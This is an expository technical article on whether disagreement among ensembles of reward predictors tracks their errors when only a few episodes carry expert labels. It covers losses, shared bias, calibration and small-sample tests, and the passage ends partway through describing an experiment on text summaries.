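# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of reward error when few episodes are labelled

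## Reward predictors, scarce labels and ensembles

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a chat assistant, by scoring what it does and adjusting the agent to raise that score, which is called the reward. A program can compute the reward in a video game, but a person has to judge whether a kitchen is tidy or an answer is helpful. Judging takes time, so experts usually label only a small share of the recorded episodes. An episode is one complete run of behaviour or one complete response. A reward predictor is a model that learns from the labelled episodes and estimates the reward an expert would give to the rest.

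Some of those estimates will be wrong. A common way to find them is to train several predictors, the members of an ensemble, and measure how far their scores spread on the same input. This spread is called their disagreement. This method relies on members disagreeing most where they are most wrong, which happens only under some conditions.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,050 recordings of a robot arm trying to put a block into a box, and an expert has labelled only 50 of them. The laboratory wants to use all the recordings to train a better controller. The same problem arises in training an assistant on 50 graded answers and 10,000 ungraded ones.

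In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this situation as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on all of them. The agent could learn from the labelled episodes alone, but very slowly. One alternative they listed was to train a model to predict the reward of unlabelled episodes, with a weighting or an uncertainty estimate because a predicted reward deserves less confidence than a known one.

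Fifty labels in 10,050 is about half a percent, which is not extreme. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used about 8,000 episodes per task from a simulated arm, and between 16 and 47 of them had detailed labels. Language-model work can label a larger share. *MemReward* (2026) labels 20% of a model's attempts at mathematics, coding and general questions and predicts the reward for the rest.

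### Labels and losses

The simplest label is a score for the whole episode. The robot reward model in *FLORA* (2026), for instance, rates an episode from 1 for complete failure to 5 for complete success, then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Write $\tau_i$ for episode $i$, $y_i$ for the expert's score and $r_\theta(\tau_i)$ for the predictor's, where $\theta$ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the squared loss small:

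$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_\theta(\tau_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

An error of 0.3 adds nine times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1. Here $n$ is 50, and with so few labels many settings of $\theta$ fit almost equally well, so researchers usually add a penalty on large values of $\theta$. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) does this with a linear predictor, which makes the method ridge regression.

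An expert can also give a reward for every step. The loss keeps its form, with the sum now running over steps:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\bigl(r_\theta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})-y_{i,t}\bigr)^2$$

The pair $(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})$ is the situation and the action at step $t$ of episode $i$, $T_i$ is that episode's length and $N$ is the total number of labelled steps. An episode's score is the sum of its predicted step rewards. When the labels are yes or no, as in the robot-arm experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues, a classification loss replaces the squared loss. Labelling steps is laborious, but it shows when things went right. An episode label in those experiments indicates only that the arm succeeded at some point in the recording.

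Step labels also make a dataset look larger than it is. The simulated arm's episodes lasted up to 400 steps, so 50 full-length episodes would yield 20,000 labelled steps. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical and all the steps come from 50 attempts, so the number of episodes is probably a better measure of how much of the world the training data covers.

The last option is to show the expert two episodes and ask which is better. A comparison contains no score, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that the expert prefers episode A to episode B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

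$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(\tau_A)-r_\theta(\tau_B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. If $\tau_i^{+}$ is the episode the expert preferred in comparison $i$ and $\tau_i^{-}$ the one that lost, the Bradley-Terry loss over $m$ comparisons is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(\tau_i^{+})-r_\theta(\tau_i^{-})\bigr)$$

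It falls as the predictor puts the preferred episode further ahead.

Comparisons became popular because people are better at comparing clips than scoring them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare clips one or two seconds long, at three to five seconds per comparison, and found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. They also tested the two losses on labels produced by a known reward function, which removed human error. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than squared loss on the clips' total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither loss was consistently better.

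The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Two ensemble members could rank all 10,000 recordings identically, one with scores around 0 and the other with scores around 5, and their standard deviation would be large on every recording. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model reward predictors, therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls each member's scores towards zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

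### Two uses for an uncertainty estimate, and two kinds of uncertainty

If the laboratory pays the expert for ten more labels, an uncertainty estimate can help identify which ten of the 10,000 recordings would improve the predictor most. The laboratory can also use the estimate when training the controller, to drop or lower doubtful predicted rewards. Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty to help choose which recordings to label, then train the controller on the predicted reward minus a multiple of the uncertainty.

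In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the right model and shrinks as data accumulate.

The expert might give 0.4 to a recording in which the block ends up balanced on the rim of the box and 0.7 to a nearly identical one. A hundred more such labels would fix the average quite precisely, but individual labels would still vary just as widely around it, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose instead that all 50 labelled recordings show a wooden block, while 300 of the unlabelled ones show a soft block that the gripper squashes. The predictor has had no chance to learn whether the expert objects to the squashing. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few labels for soft-block recordings might remove most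 of it.

Labelling the squashed block next would be more useful, but a method that looks only at total uncertainty could keep sending the expert back to the rim. This is a practical risk with comparisons, because people may choose more or less at random between two similar items. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), which used human comparisons of text summaries, describes aleatoric uncertainty as varying a great deal from pair to pair and often being large enough to obscure the epistemic part. The Bradley-Terry model separates the two, at least in theory. It treats the expert's choice as random and the reward function as deterministic, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

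### The deep ensemble recipe

For a linear predictor with known features, a formula gives the epistemic uncertainty directly. Neural networks have no formula that is both exact and affordable. The Bayesian approach puts a probability distribution over all the network's weights, and the exact calculation is out of reach, so people approximate it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered something much easier to implement. For a numerical target such as a reward, it goes like this:

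1. Choose the number of members, $M$. Their default is 5.
2. Give every member two outputs for each input: a predicted mean $\mu_m$ and a predicted variance $\sigma_m^2$, which stands for the noise in the label.
3. Start each member from its own random weights.
4. Train each member separately on the whole labelled set, shuffled into its own random order. The loss for a label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma_m^2+(y-\mu_m)^2/(2\sigma_m^2)$, so a member pays for large errors, pays more if it predicted little noise, and also pays for predicting a lot of noise everywhere.
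5. Optionally, add slightly altered copies of the training inputs, with the alteration chosen to raise the loss, so that predictions stay smooth around the labelled points.
6. Average the members' means to get the prediction $\mu_*$, and combine their variances.

The combined variance splits into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m-\mu_*\bigr)^2$$

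The first part is the average noise the members predict, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how far apart their predicted means are, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Ensembles of reward predictors usually keep only the second part. Each member gives a single score and trains with the squared or the Bradley-Terry loss. If the members share the same labels and differ only in random initialization and data order, the result is a plain ensemble. With $r_m(\tau)$ for the score of member $m$ and $\bar r(\tau)$ for the average over members, disagreement on episode $\tau$ is the standard deviation

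$$d(\tau)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r_m(\tau)-\bar r(\tau)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose five members score a wooden-block recording at 0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.74. The mean is 0.66 and the disagreement is about 0.06. They score a soft-block recording at 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.52 and a disagreement of about 0.30. The laboratory would send the soft-block recording to the expert and rely on the mean score for the wooden-block one. That score could still be wrong, because an error that all five members share does not increase $d$.

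Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called this shortened version, the spread of several squared-loss networks, a common heuristic. They compared it with their own method on a toy problem, 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and it did worse. Some of the gap may arise because their uncertainty band had to account for label noise, which disagreement leaves out by design. The result is still a reason to be cautious about reading $d$ as the size of the likely error rather than as a rough ranking of which scores are less reliable.

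### Backbone and head

Fifty labels are far too few to train a network to recognise objects in images. The simulated arm of Konyushkova and colleagues has two cameras, each producing images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a predictor trained from scratch would have to learn from the labels alone that some of those pixels form a block and others a box. Learning to interpret text from so few labels is no easier. Reward predictors therefore usually start with a backbone, a network that has already learned about images or text from large amounts of unlabelled data. The backbone turns an episode into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that describe its content. A small trainable part, the head, turns the feature vector into a reward.

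A linear head on 1,000 features has 1,001 parameters to learn, including the constant. That is still twenty times the number of labels, which is one reason the penalty on $\theta$ matters, but the backbones in *RewardUQ* are far larger, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The backbone is frozen if training on the labels does not change it. An ensemble then consists of several heads on one backbone, and it takes little compute because the laboratory computes the features of its 10,050 recordings once and every head reuses them. In fine-tuning, training changes the backbone as well. Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model for each member, replaced its last layer with a random linear one and trained the entire network on human comparisons. They note that fine-tuning needs far fewer labels than training from scratch. They cite Ziegler and colleagues, who found 5,000 comparisons enough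 to teach a language model a style of writing that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. Fine-tuning may give a worse uncertainty estimate than training from scratch, though, since members that start from the same backbone have less room to differ.

### From query by committee to reward ensembles

Asking for labels where models disagree is older than deep learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same data and asking for the label of an input that half the committee calls positive and half negative. On two toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, but only as a slow power law when inputs were picked at random. These results assumed labels without noise, a true rule that the models could represent exactly, and committee members drawn at random from all the rules that fit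 the labels so far. The deep ensembles of 2016 were instead designed to estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is, and nothing guarantees that networks trained from different random weights are a fair sample of the rules that fit. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which labels to collect for reward predictors. They trained three predictors on resampled sets of comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Even so, ensembles spread, and *RewardUQ* describes them as the predominant way to estimate reward uncertainty when training language models on human feedback.

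## What disagreement measures and what it misses

The laboratory computes disagreement from the members' scores alone, without the true reward. Any link between disagreement and error therefore depends on how the members relate to the truth. Four premises would together justify trusting it:

1. Members differ wherever the labels leave the reward open.
2. The members' spread covers the reward functions that fit the labels.
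3. The true reward is like one more draw from that spread, so the error that all members share is small.
4. The spread grows as episodes become less like the labelled ones.

Members can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the labels. A linear head trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights has one best setting of its weights. If the laboratory trains five such heads on one frozen backbone from different random starts, they all end up at that setting, and their disagreement is zero on every recording, including those with soft blocks. Neural networks have many good settings, but *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), which uses ensembles in reinforcement learning, warns that members with independent starting weights may still become similar because they follow similar learning trajectories. Network size may matter too. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*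 (2024) found that disagreement collapses as networks get wider, possibly because a wide network already acts like an average of many smaller ones, which varies less than the individual networks do.

Ensemble members can also disagree widely without any of them being right. Suppose the backbone's features do not encode whether a block is squashed. Five heads may assign quite different rewards to a block on the rim, but none of them can penalise squashing, even though a reward function that did would fit the 50 wooden-block labels equally well. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that plain ensembles are further restricted because all their variation comes from randomness in training, and none from the sampling of the data.

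Even if the ensemble's spread includes the true reward function, that function may lie at the edge. For example, if training favours rewards that depend on how close the block is to the box, most members will score a near miss highly. An expert who counts near misses as failures would find nearly all the members' scores too high. If disagreement does not increase on episodes unlike the labelled ones, it could be as low for a recording of an unfamiliar object as for a routine recording.

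The laboratory can check some of this without the expert by measuring how much the ensemble members differ on unusual recordings. It needs labels to check whether the true reward resembles another draw from the same distribution as the members.

### Shared and independent error

Take one episode $\tau$ and write $r^*(\tau)$ for its true reward. Imagine training an enormous number of members on the same labels, changing only the random seed. Their average score differs from $r^*(\tau)$ by some amount $s$, the shared error. The error of a single member is then

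$$r_m(\tau)-r^*(\tau)=s+\varepsilon_m$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ averages zero over seeds and has variance $v$. The seeds are independent, so the $\varepsilon_m$ are too. Averaging $M$ members leaves $s$ as it was and shrinks the variance of the rest to $v/M$. The expected squared error of the mean score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar r(\tau)-r^*(\tau))^2\bigr]=s^2+\frac{v}{M}$$

Disagreement depends on the distances $r_m-\bar r$. Both terms contain $s$, so it cancels, and the expected value of $d^2$ is just $v$.

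Suppose $s=0.3$ and $\sqrt v=0.1$ on a soft-block recording. With 5 members, the expected squared error is $0.09+0.01/5=0.092$, so the typical error is about 0.30, while the disagreement is about 0.1. With 50 members, the expected squared error is 0.0902, and the typical error and disagreement are still about 0.30 and 0.1. The extra members only make the disagreement a steadier estimate of $\sqrt v$. If the $\varepsilon_m$ follow a normal distribution, $d$ falls between about 0.03 and 0.17 in 95% of 5-member ensembles, and between about 0.08 and 0.12 in 95% of 50-member ensembles.

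Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found this kind of error in ensembles of language-model reward predictors (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023). In one example, the ensemble reduced the damage when a single member gave a high score to an off-topic reply. In another, every member gave a positive score to a reply that was much too long and did not answer the question. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which studies neural networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, describes a simpler cause. Its small networks could not represent the target well, so their predictions had a fixed bias that ensembling did not remove. Only more expressive networks reduced it much.

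The Bayesian reading of an ensemble gives a much more cheerful answer. The labels leave many reward functions possible, and the truth and the members are all independent draws from the same distribution over them. On episode $\tau$, the draws have some mean and variance $v$. The truth differs from that mean by an amount with variance $v$, and the average of the members differs from it by an amount with variance $v/M$. So

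$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar r(\tau)-r^*(\tau))^2\bigr]=v\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{M}\Bigr)$$

With $\sqrt v=0.1$, the typical error is 0.110 for 5 members and 0.101 for 50, so a disagreement of 0.1 is a close estimate of the error. The two formulas agree when $s^2$ equals $v$ on average. Treating the truth as one more draw thus allows for shared error but limits it to about the size of the spread, whereas the shared error in the soft-block example was three times that size.

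An exact identity shows why the members' scores alone cannot settle the matter. For any ensemble and any episode,

$$(\bar r-r^*)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m-r^*)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m-\bar r)^2$$

The squared error of the ensemble's mean equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. If the members' average error stays the same, more disagreement therefore makes the mean more accurate, because more of the individual errors cancel. High disagreement indicates a less accurate mean only if the members' average error grows by more than the spread, and measuring that error takes labels. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) called the spread, averaged over unlabelled data, the ensemble's ambiguity. They estimated the ensemble's error by combining the ambiguity with cross-validation, which holds out each part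 of the labelled data in turn and tests on it.

### Tracking in rank and in scale

Disagreement tracks error in rank if it is larger where the error is larger. It tracks error in scale if its size also matches the size of the error. These invented scores come from an ensemble with three members:

| Recording | Members' scores | Mean | True reward | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
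| Block in the box | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Block beside the box | 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Squashed block in the box | 0.74, 0.80, 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Disagreement ranks the three recordings in the correct order of error, but it understates the size of every error by a factor of five.

Even if the Bayesian reading is correct, some recordings with a disagreement of 0.1 will have almost no error and others an error of 0.2. Tracking in scale therefore means that among many recordings with a disagreement near 0.1, the typical error is also near 0.1. Comparing averages over the whole dataset is not enough to check this. If three recordings have disagreements of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the averages match even though the recording with the most disagreement has the least error.

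To choose which ten recordings to send to the expert, the laboratory mostly needs disagreement to be higher where the error is higher. If it subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward, the size of the disagreement matters too. A constant ratio between error and disagreement would be enough, since the laboratory could multiply every disagreement in the table by 5. It could estimate that multiplier from held-out labels, but if all the labels are for wooden blocks, the right multiplier for soft ones may be quite different.

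A method that suits one purpose may not suit another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, 2026) compared standard methods on datasets with dense human annotations. The methods ranked substantially differently by their value for decisions than they did on the usual proxy tasks, and some pairs swapped places between the top and the bottom.

### How bias distorts both kinds of uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* that shared error undermines most current methods for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The programme of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference lists a later version as a position paper, whose title describes these methods as "fundamentally incomplete".

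Their running example is a deep ensemble whose members predict both a mean and a noise variance. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the true mean is

$$f(x)=\sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)$$

This function oscillates about seven times before $x$ reaches 0.3 and is smooth after that. Most of the training points lie on the smooth side. The noise has variance $x^4$, so it is tiny on the left and large on the right. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the function oscillates and there are few training points, and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

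Jiménez and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on 50, 100 and 500 points. With 100 points, the average variance between members was 0.007, which corresponds to a disagreement of about 0.08, while the average bias was 0.147. With 500 points, the disagreement fell to about 0.06 and the bias to 0.100. Across the methods they tested, bias was often larger than the estimated epistemic uncertainty and largely uncorrelated with it. Disagreement may therefore both understate the size of reward errors and rank them wrongly.

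On the left, the ensemble also predicted far too much noise. The likely reason, they suggest, is that the data points lay roughly symmetrically around the predicted mean, so the network treated its own systematic error as randomness in the labels. The loss function encourages this. For a network with predicted mean $\hat f(x)$ and true noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the expected value of the predicted noise variance is

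$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)]=\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2+\sigma^2(x)$$

If the ensemble members share an error of 0.3 and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted noise variance is $0.09+0.01=0.10$, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. A laboratory relying on this estimate would conclude that the expert's scores for soft blocks were erratic and that more labels would not help, when a few more might fix the problem. Most reward ensembles do not predict noise, so their shared error appears in neither the disagreement nor a noise estimate.

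Jiménez and colleagues also object that deep ensembles underestimate variance. They drew 20 datasets of each size and trained 10 networks on each to see how much predictions vary when both the data and the seed change. With 100 points, the variance was 0.041, about six times the deep ensemble's estimate. An ensemble trained on one dataset cannot show how its predictions would have changed with another. For the laboratory, $s$ therefore includes error that depends on which 50 recordings the expert happened to label, as well as bias in the strict sense of error that remains after averaging over many such sets. Resampling the labels is an attempt to recover the missing variance.

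The example is artificial, and its function is hard by design. A reward may be a much smoother function of a good backbone's features. However, the paper reports the same problems on a real dataset, using 500 networks trained on 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 observations each. The cancellation of $s$ also follows from algebra, so it affects every ensemble, though the size of $s$ varies from case to case.

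They advise users in high-stakes settings to check bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The lower-bound advice fits deep ensembles but not every method in their results. With 100 points, two approximate Bayesian methods gave variances of 2.1 and 4.2, more than 50 times the variance measured by retraining on new datasets.

### When variance is still useful

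Researchers have long used variance to choose which data to label, even when their learners are biased. Cohn (1996) chose new training inputs only to minimise the learner's variance. In a paper on bias, Cohn acknowledged that few learners are unbiased in practice and that bias is often a large part of the error. He also observed that minimising variance seemed to work well, even when there was, strictly speaking, no variance to minimise. This may be because variance formulas give large values where data are sparse, and bias is often large in the same places.

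Variance is also informative if the shared error is roughly constant. Suppose every recording has $s=0.3$, while $\sqrt v$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.2. The expected error of a five-member mean then rises with $v$, but only from 0.301 to 0.313. Recordings with more disagreement therefore tend to have higher expected error, but the differences are too small to matter if the laboratory needs the exact reward. If it only wants to compare recordings, it can ignore $s$, because adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change their order. The remaining error has variance $v/M$, and disagreement tracks it well.

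In the most favourable case, shared error rises and falls with the spread. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, found this in large image classifiers. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on resampled training sets from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured squared bias and variance for each test image. On images the classifier got right, the two were about equal. A straight line relating their logarithms explained about 98% of the variation, and three other combinations of network and dataset gave similar results. If $s^2=v$, the expected squared error is $v(1+1/M)$, as in the Bayesian reading.

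There are several reasons to doubt that this pattern would hold with 50 labels. On images that the classifier got wrong, squared bias exceeded variance, so disagreement understated the error where a warning would have been most useful. The pattern also failed in small networks, and the image datasets had tens of thousands of labels or more. Classification itself probably helps produce the pattern, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the members' average probability for the correct answer is 0.99, they have very little room to differ. When a recording's true reward is 0.5, scores can err in either direction, so members can differ widely while averaging the right score, or agree closely on a wrong one.

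Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, replies to Jiménez and colleagues more directly. He agrees that spread cannot encode bias, but argues that it can still be trustworthy locally if the model satisfies a condition he calls epistemic calibration. For yes-or-no labels, take all the inputs on which the members give a particular set of probabilities, with mean $\mu$ and variance $u$. If a fraction $p$ of those inputs are actually positive, the members' average squared distance from $p$ is

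$$(p-\mu)^2+u$$

Epistemic calibration requires this to equal $u$, which happens only if $p=\mu$. The shared error must therefore average to zero across inputs that get the same scores, but it need not be zero on each input. An ensemble that overrates soft blocks and underrates wooden ones by the same amount could meet this condition if the two kinds of recording are equally common and get the same scores.

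Hoarau's experiments suggest that calibration depends heavily on whether the model suits the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between two classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on a toy problem where a straight boundary was right. But on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it was the second worst of the methods that measure uncertainty by variance. Calibration also depended on the number of labels. On the toy problem, the calibration error of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. This is encouraging for a laboratory with 50 labels, though its problem is unlikely to be as simple. Checking calibration is harder still, because labelled examples must be grouped by the scores of every member at once, and the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of members.

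With few labels, the case for disagreement is strongest when the backbone's features already make the reward easy to represent, the unlabelled recordings resemble the labelled ones, and training needs only a mild penalty on large weights. The last condition is hard to meet with 50 labels and 1,000 features. Suppose that without a penalty the members' scores would centre on the true reward of 0.9 with a disagreement of 0.1. A penalty that pulls every score halfway towards 0.5 halves the disagreement to 0.05 but moves the centre to 0.7, so the members share an error of 0.2. The smaller disagreement is therefore not evidence of a better score, although the penalty may still be worthwhile because it can prevent much larger errors elsewhere.

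The laboratory could hold out 10 of its 50 labelled recordings and compare the ensemble's errors on them with its disagreement. With only ten recordings the comparison would be rough, and label noise would inflate the measured errors. It could still show that the typical error is 0.3 when disagreement is 0.1, provided the ten included the kind of recording that the ensemble members get wrong.

### The arbitrary constant in scores learned from comparisons

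Members trained on comparisons also have the opposite problem. They can disagree enormously because adding a constant to all of a member's scores doesn't change its Bradley-Terry loss. With language models, people normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so a predictor can even add a different constant for each prompt, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain. One member could add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 2 from the score of every answer about tax without changing its loss. Subtracting each member's overall average score would not undo this. The minimum or median of the members' scores would also be meaningless, since the minimum would tend to come from whichever member had the lowest constant.

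Suppose three members score answer A at 0.4, 5.5 and −2.7, and answer B to the same prompt at 0.1, 5.1 and −2.9. The disagreement is about 4 on each answer. But the members score A higher than B by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so their disagreement about the difference is only 0.1.

The constant can make a confidence interval far too wide. *RewardUQ* calculates the upper bound on the probability that people prefer A from the highest plausible score for A and the lowest for B, and the lower bound from the lowest for A and the highest for B. If the plausible range is one standard deviation either side of the mean, the interval for these two answers runs from almost 0 to almost 1. Using the differences between the two scores instead gives an interval from about 0.55 to 0.60.

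The term that pulls scores towards zero in *RewardUQ* comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who add this centring penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss over $m$ comparisons:

$$L_{\text{centred}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(r_\theta(\tau_i^{+})+r_\theta(\tau_i^{-})\bigr)^2$$

Adding $C$ to both scores in a pair changes their sum by $2C$ but not their difference, so the penalty is lowest for the constant that puts the pair's midpoint at zero. The weight $\eta$ is small so that the penalty selects among equally good solutions without distorting the differences. The penalty applies only to prompts in the training data, so the members' constants will match on a new prompt only if the centring generalises.

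Score differences avoid that problem because the constant cancels on any prompt. To choose which pair to show the expert, the laboratory can compute $r_m(\tau_A)-r_m(\tau_B)$ for each member and take the standard deviation across members. To judge a single answer, it can subtract each member's average score over several answers to the same prompt. Predictors trained on scores for individual episodes need neither step, since the labels fix the constant. Neither correction removes error that all members share. If every member overrates long answers by 0.3 compared with short ones, every difference between a long answer and a short one will be wrong by 0.3, and this error will not add to the measured disagreement.

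## How well disagreement has predicted reward error in experiments

To test whether disagreement tracks error, researchers have to know the error, which is difficult with human labels. A single comparison doesn't reveal the probability that the expert would prefer answer A, so researchers can't calculate how wrong a prediction of 0.7 was for that pair. Some experiments therefore use an oracle reward, a known function that stands in for the true reward. Others average over many human comparisons. Most of the favourable results come from a third kind of experiment, which tests whether disagreement helps with a task, such as choosing what to label, without measuring the error.

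### Measures of tracking

With an oracle reward, the usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. Sort $n$ episodes by disagreement and then by error, and let $k_i$ be the difference between episode $i$'s positions in the two lists. If there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i k_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. It depends only on rank, so an ensemble that understates every error by a factor of five can still have a correlation of 1.

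Even for an ideal ensemble, the rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the error would be well below 1, because disagreement can only indicate an error's typical size. For example, suppose each recording's error follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the disagreement, and disagreement is log-normal with a median of 0.1 and about two thirds of recordings between 0.06 and 0.16. The rank correlation is then only about 0.45. It would be higher if disagreement varied more between recordings.

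For human comparisons, researchers often report the expected calibration error. They group predictions into bins by predicted probability. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, with an average predicted probability $\bar p_b$, and people actually chose the first answer in a fraction $f_b$ of them, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|f_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Calibration error measures the accuracy of the ensemble's average prediction and does not involve disagreement. An ensemble that predicts 0.6 for every pair and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, even if its members disagree at random.

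*RewardUQ* adds a similar measure, bound calibration error, for the upper and lower bounds on each predicted probability. It measures how far the observed frequency in a bin falls outside the average bounds, and does not penalize bounds that are too loose. An interval from 0 to 1 on every pair would therefore score perfectly. A low score is evidence that the intervals are not too narrow on average, but they could still be uninformative.

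Confident mistakes are easier to interpret. *RewardUQ* gives each answer a range of plausible scores and treats a prediction as confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all comparisons on which the prediction is confident and wrong, and the confident true rate is the share on which it is confident and right.

Finally, researchers can label the most disputed items, retrain the predictor and see whether it improves more than with randomly chosen labels. This is close to what the laboratory wants to do with its ten extra labels, but it is indirect evidence that disagreement tracks error. Even if disagreement tracks error well, labelling the disputed items might work no better than random labelling when all the items are about equally informative. Any advantage might also have another cause, such as the disputed items being more varied.

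### What a small test set can show

Suppose the laboratory holds out 20 of its 50 labelled recordings and finds a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error. A standard way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.377 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{17}\approx0.243$. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.69. Disagreement could be useless, or it could be better than in the idealised example above. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, and the interval for ranks is slightly wider.)

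| Held-out episodes | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.35 to 0.81 |
| 20 | −0.10 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 to 0.41 |

The laboratory would need about 31 held-out recordings to exclude a correlation of zero between disagreement and reward error, which would leave 19 for training. To distinguish an ensemble with a correlation of 0.25 from one with 0.36 on separate test sets, it would need more than 500 episodes in each set. Labelling individual steps doesn't make up for having few episodes, since errors within an episode are likely to be similar.

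The other measures are no better with so few labels. If an ensemble makes no confident mistakes on 20 comparisons, its true rate of confident mistakes could be as high as 14%. Calibration error is noisy and also biased upward, because chance differences between predictions and outcomes count as miscalibration. With 20 comparisons in ten bins, each bin has about two. If both predictions in a bin are 0.7 and the true probability is also 0.7, the average gap between prediction and observed frequency is still about 0.29.

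### A direct test on text summaries

Gleave and Irving seem to have been the first to test disagreement between reward predictors directly against error. They used human comparisons of machine-written summaries, training on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries and testing on another 50,719. They also tested on unfamiliar material, using 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. Their main predictor was a version of DeepMind's language model Gopher with 417 million parameters, and some experiments used versions with 117 million and 1.3 billion. They trained each ensemble member on a random half of the training comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

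They first tested whether disagreement helps to choose labels. At each step, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for only one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of choosing that one:

- at random;
- the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to one half;
- the comparison with the highest predicted reward according to a randomly picked member (Thompson sampling);
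- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

None of the other rules was significantly better than random choice over five training runs each. The result was the same in a shorter experiment with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

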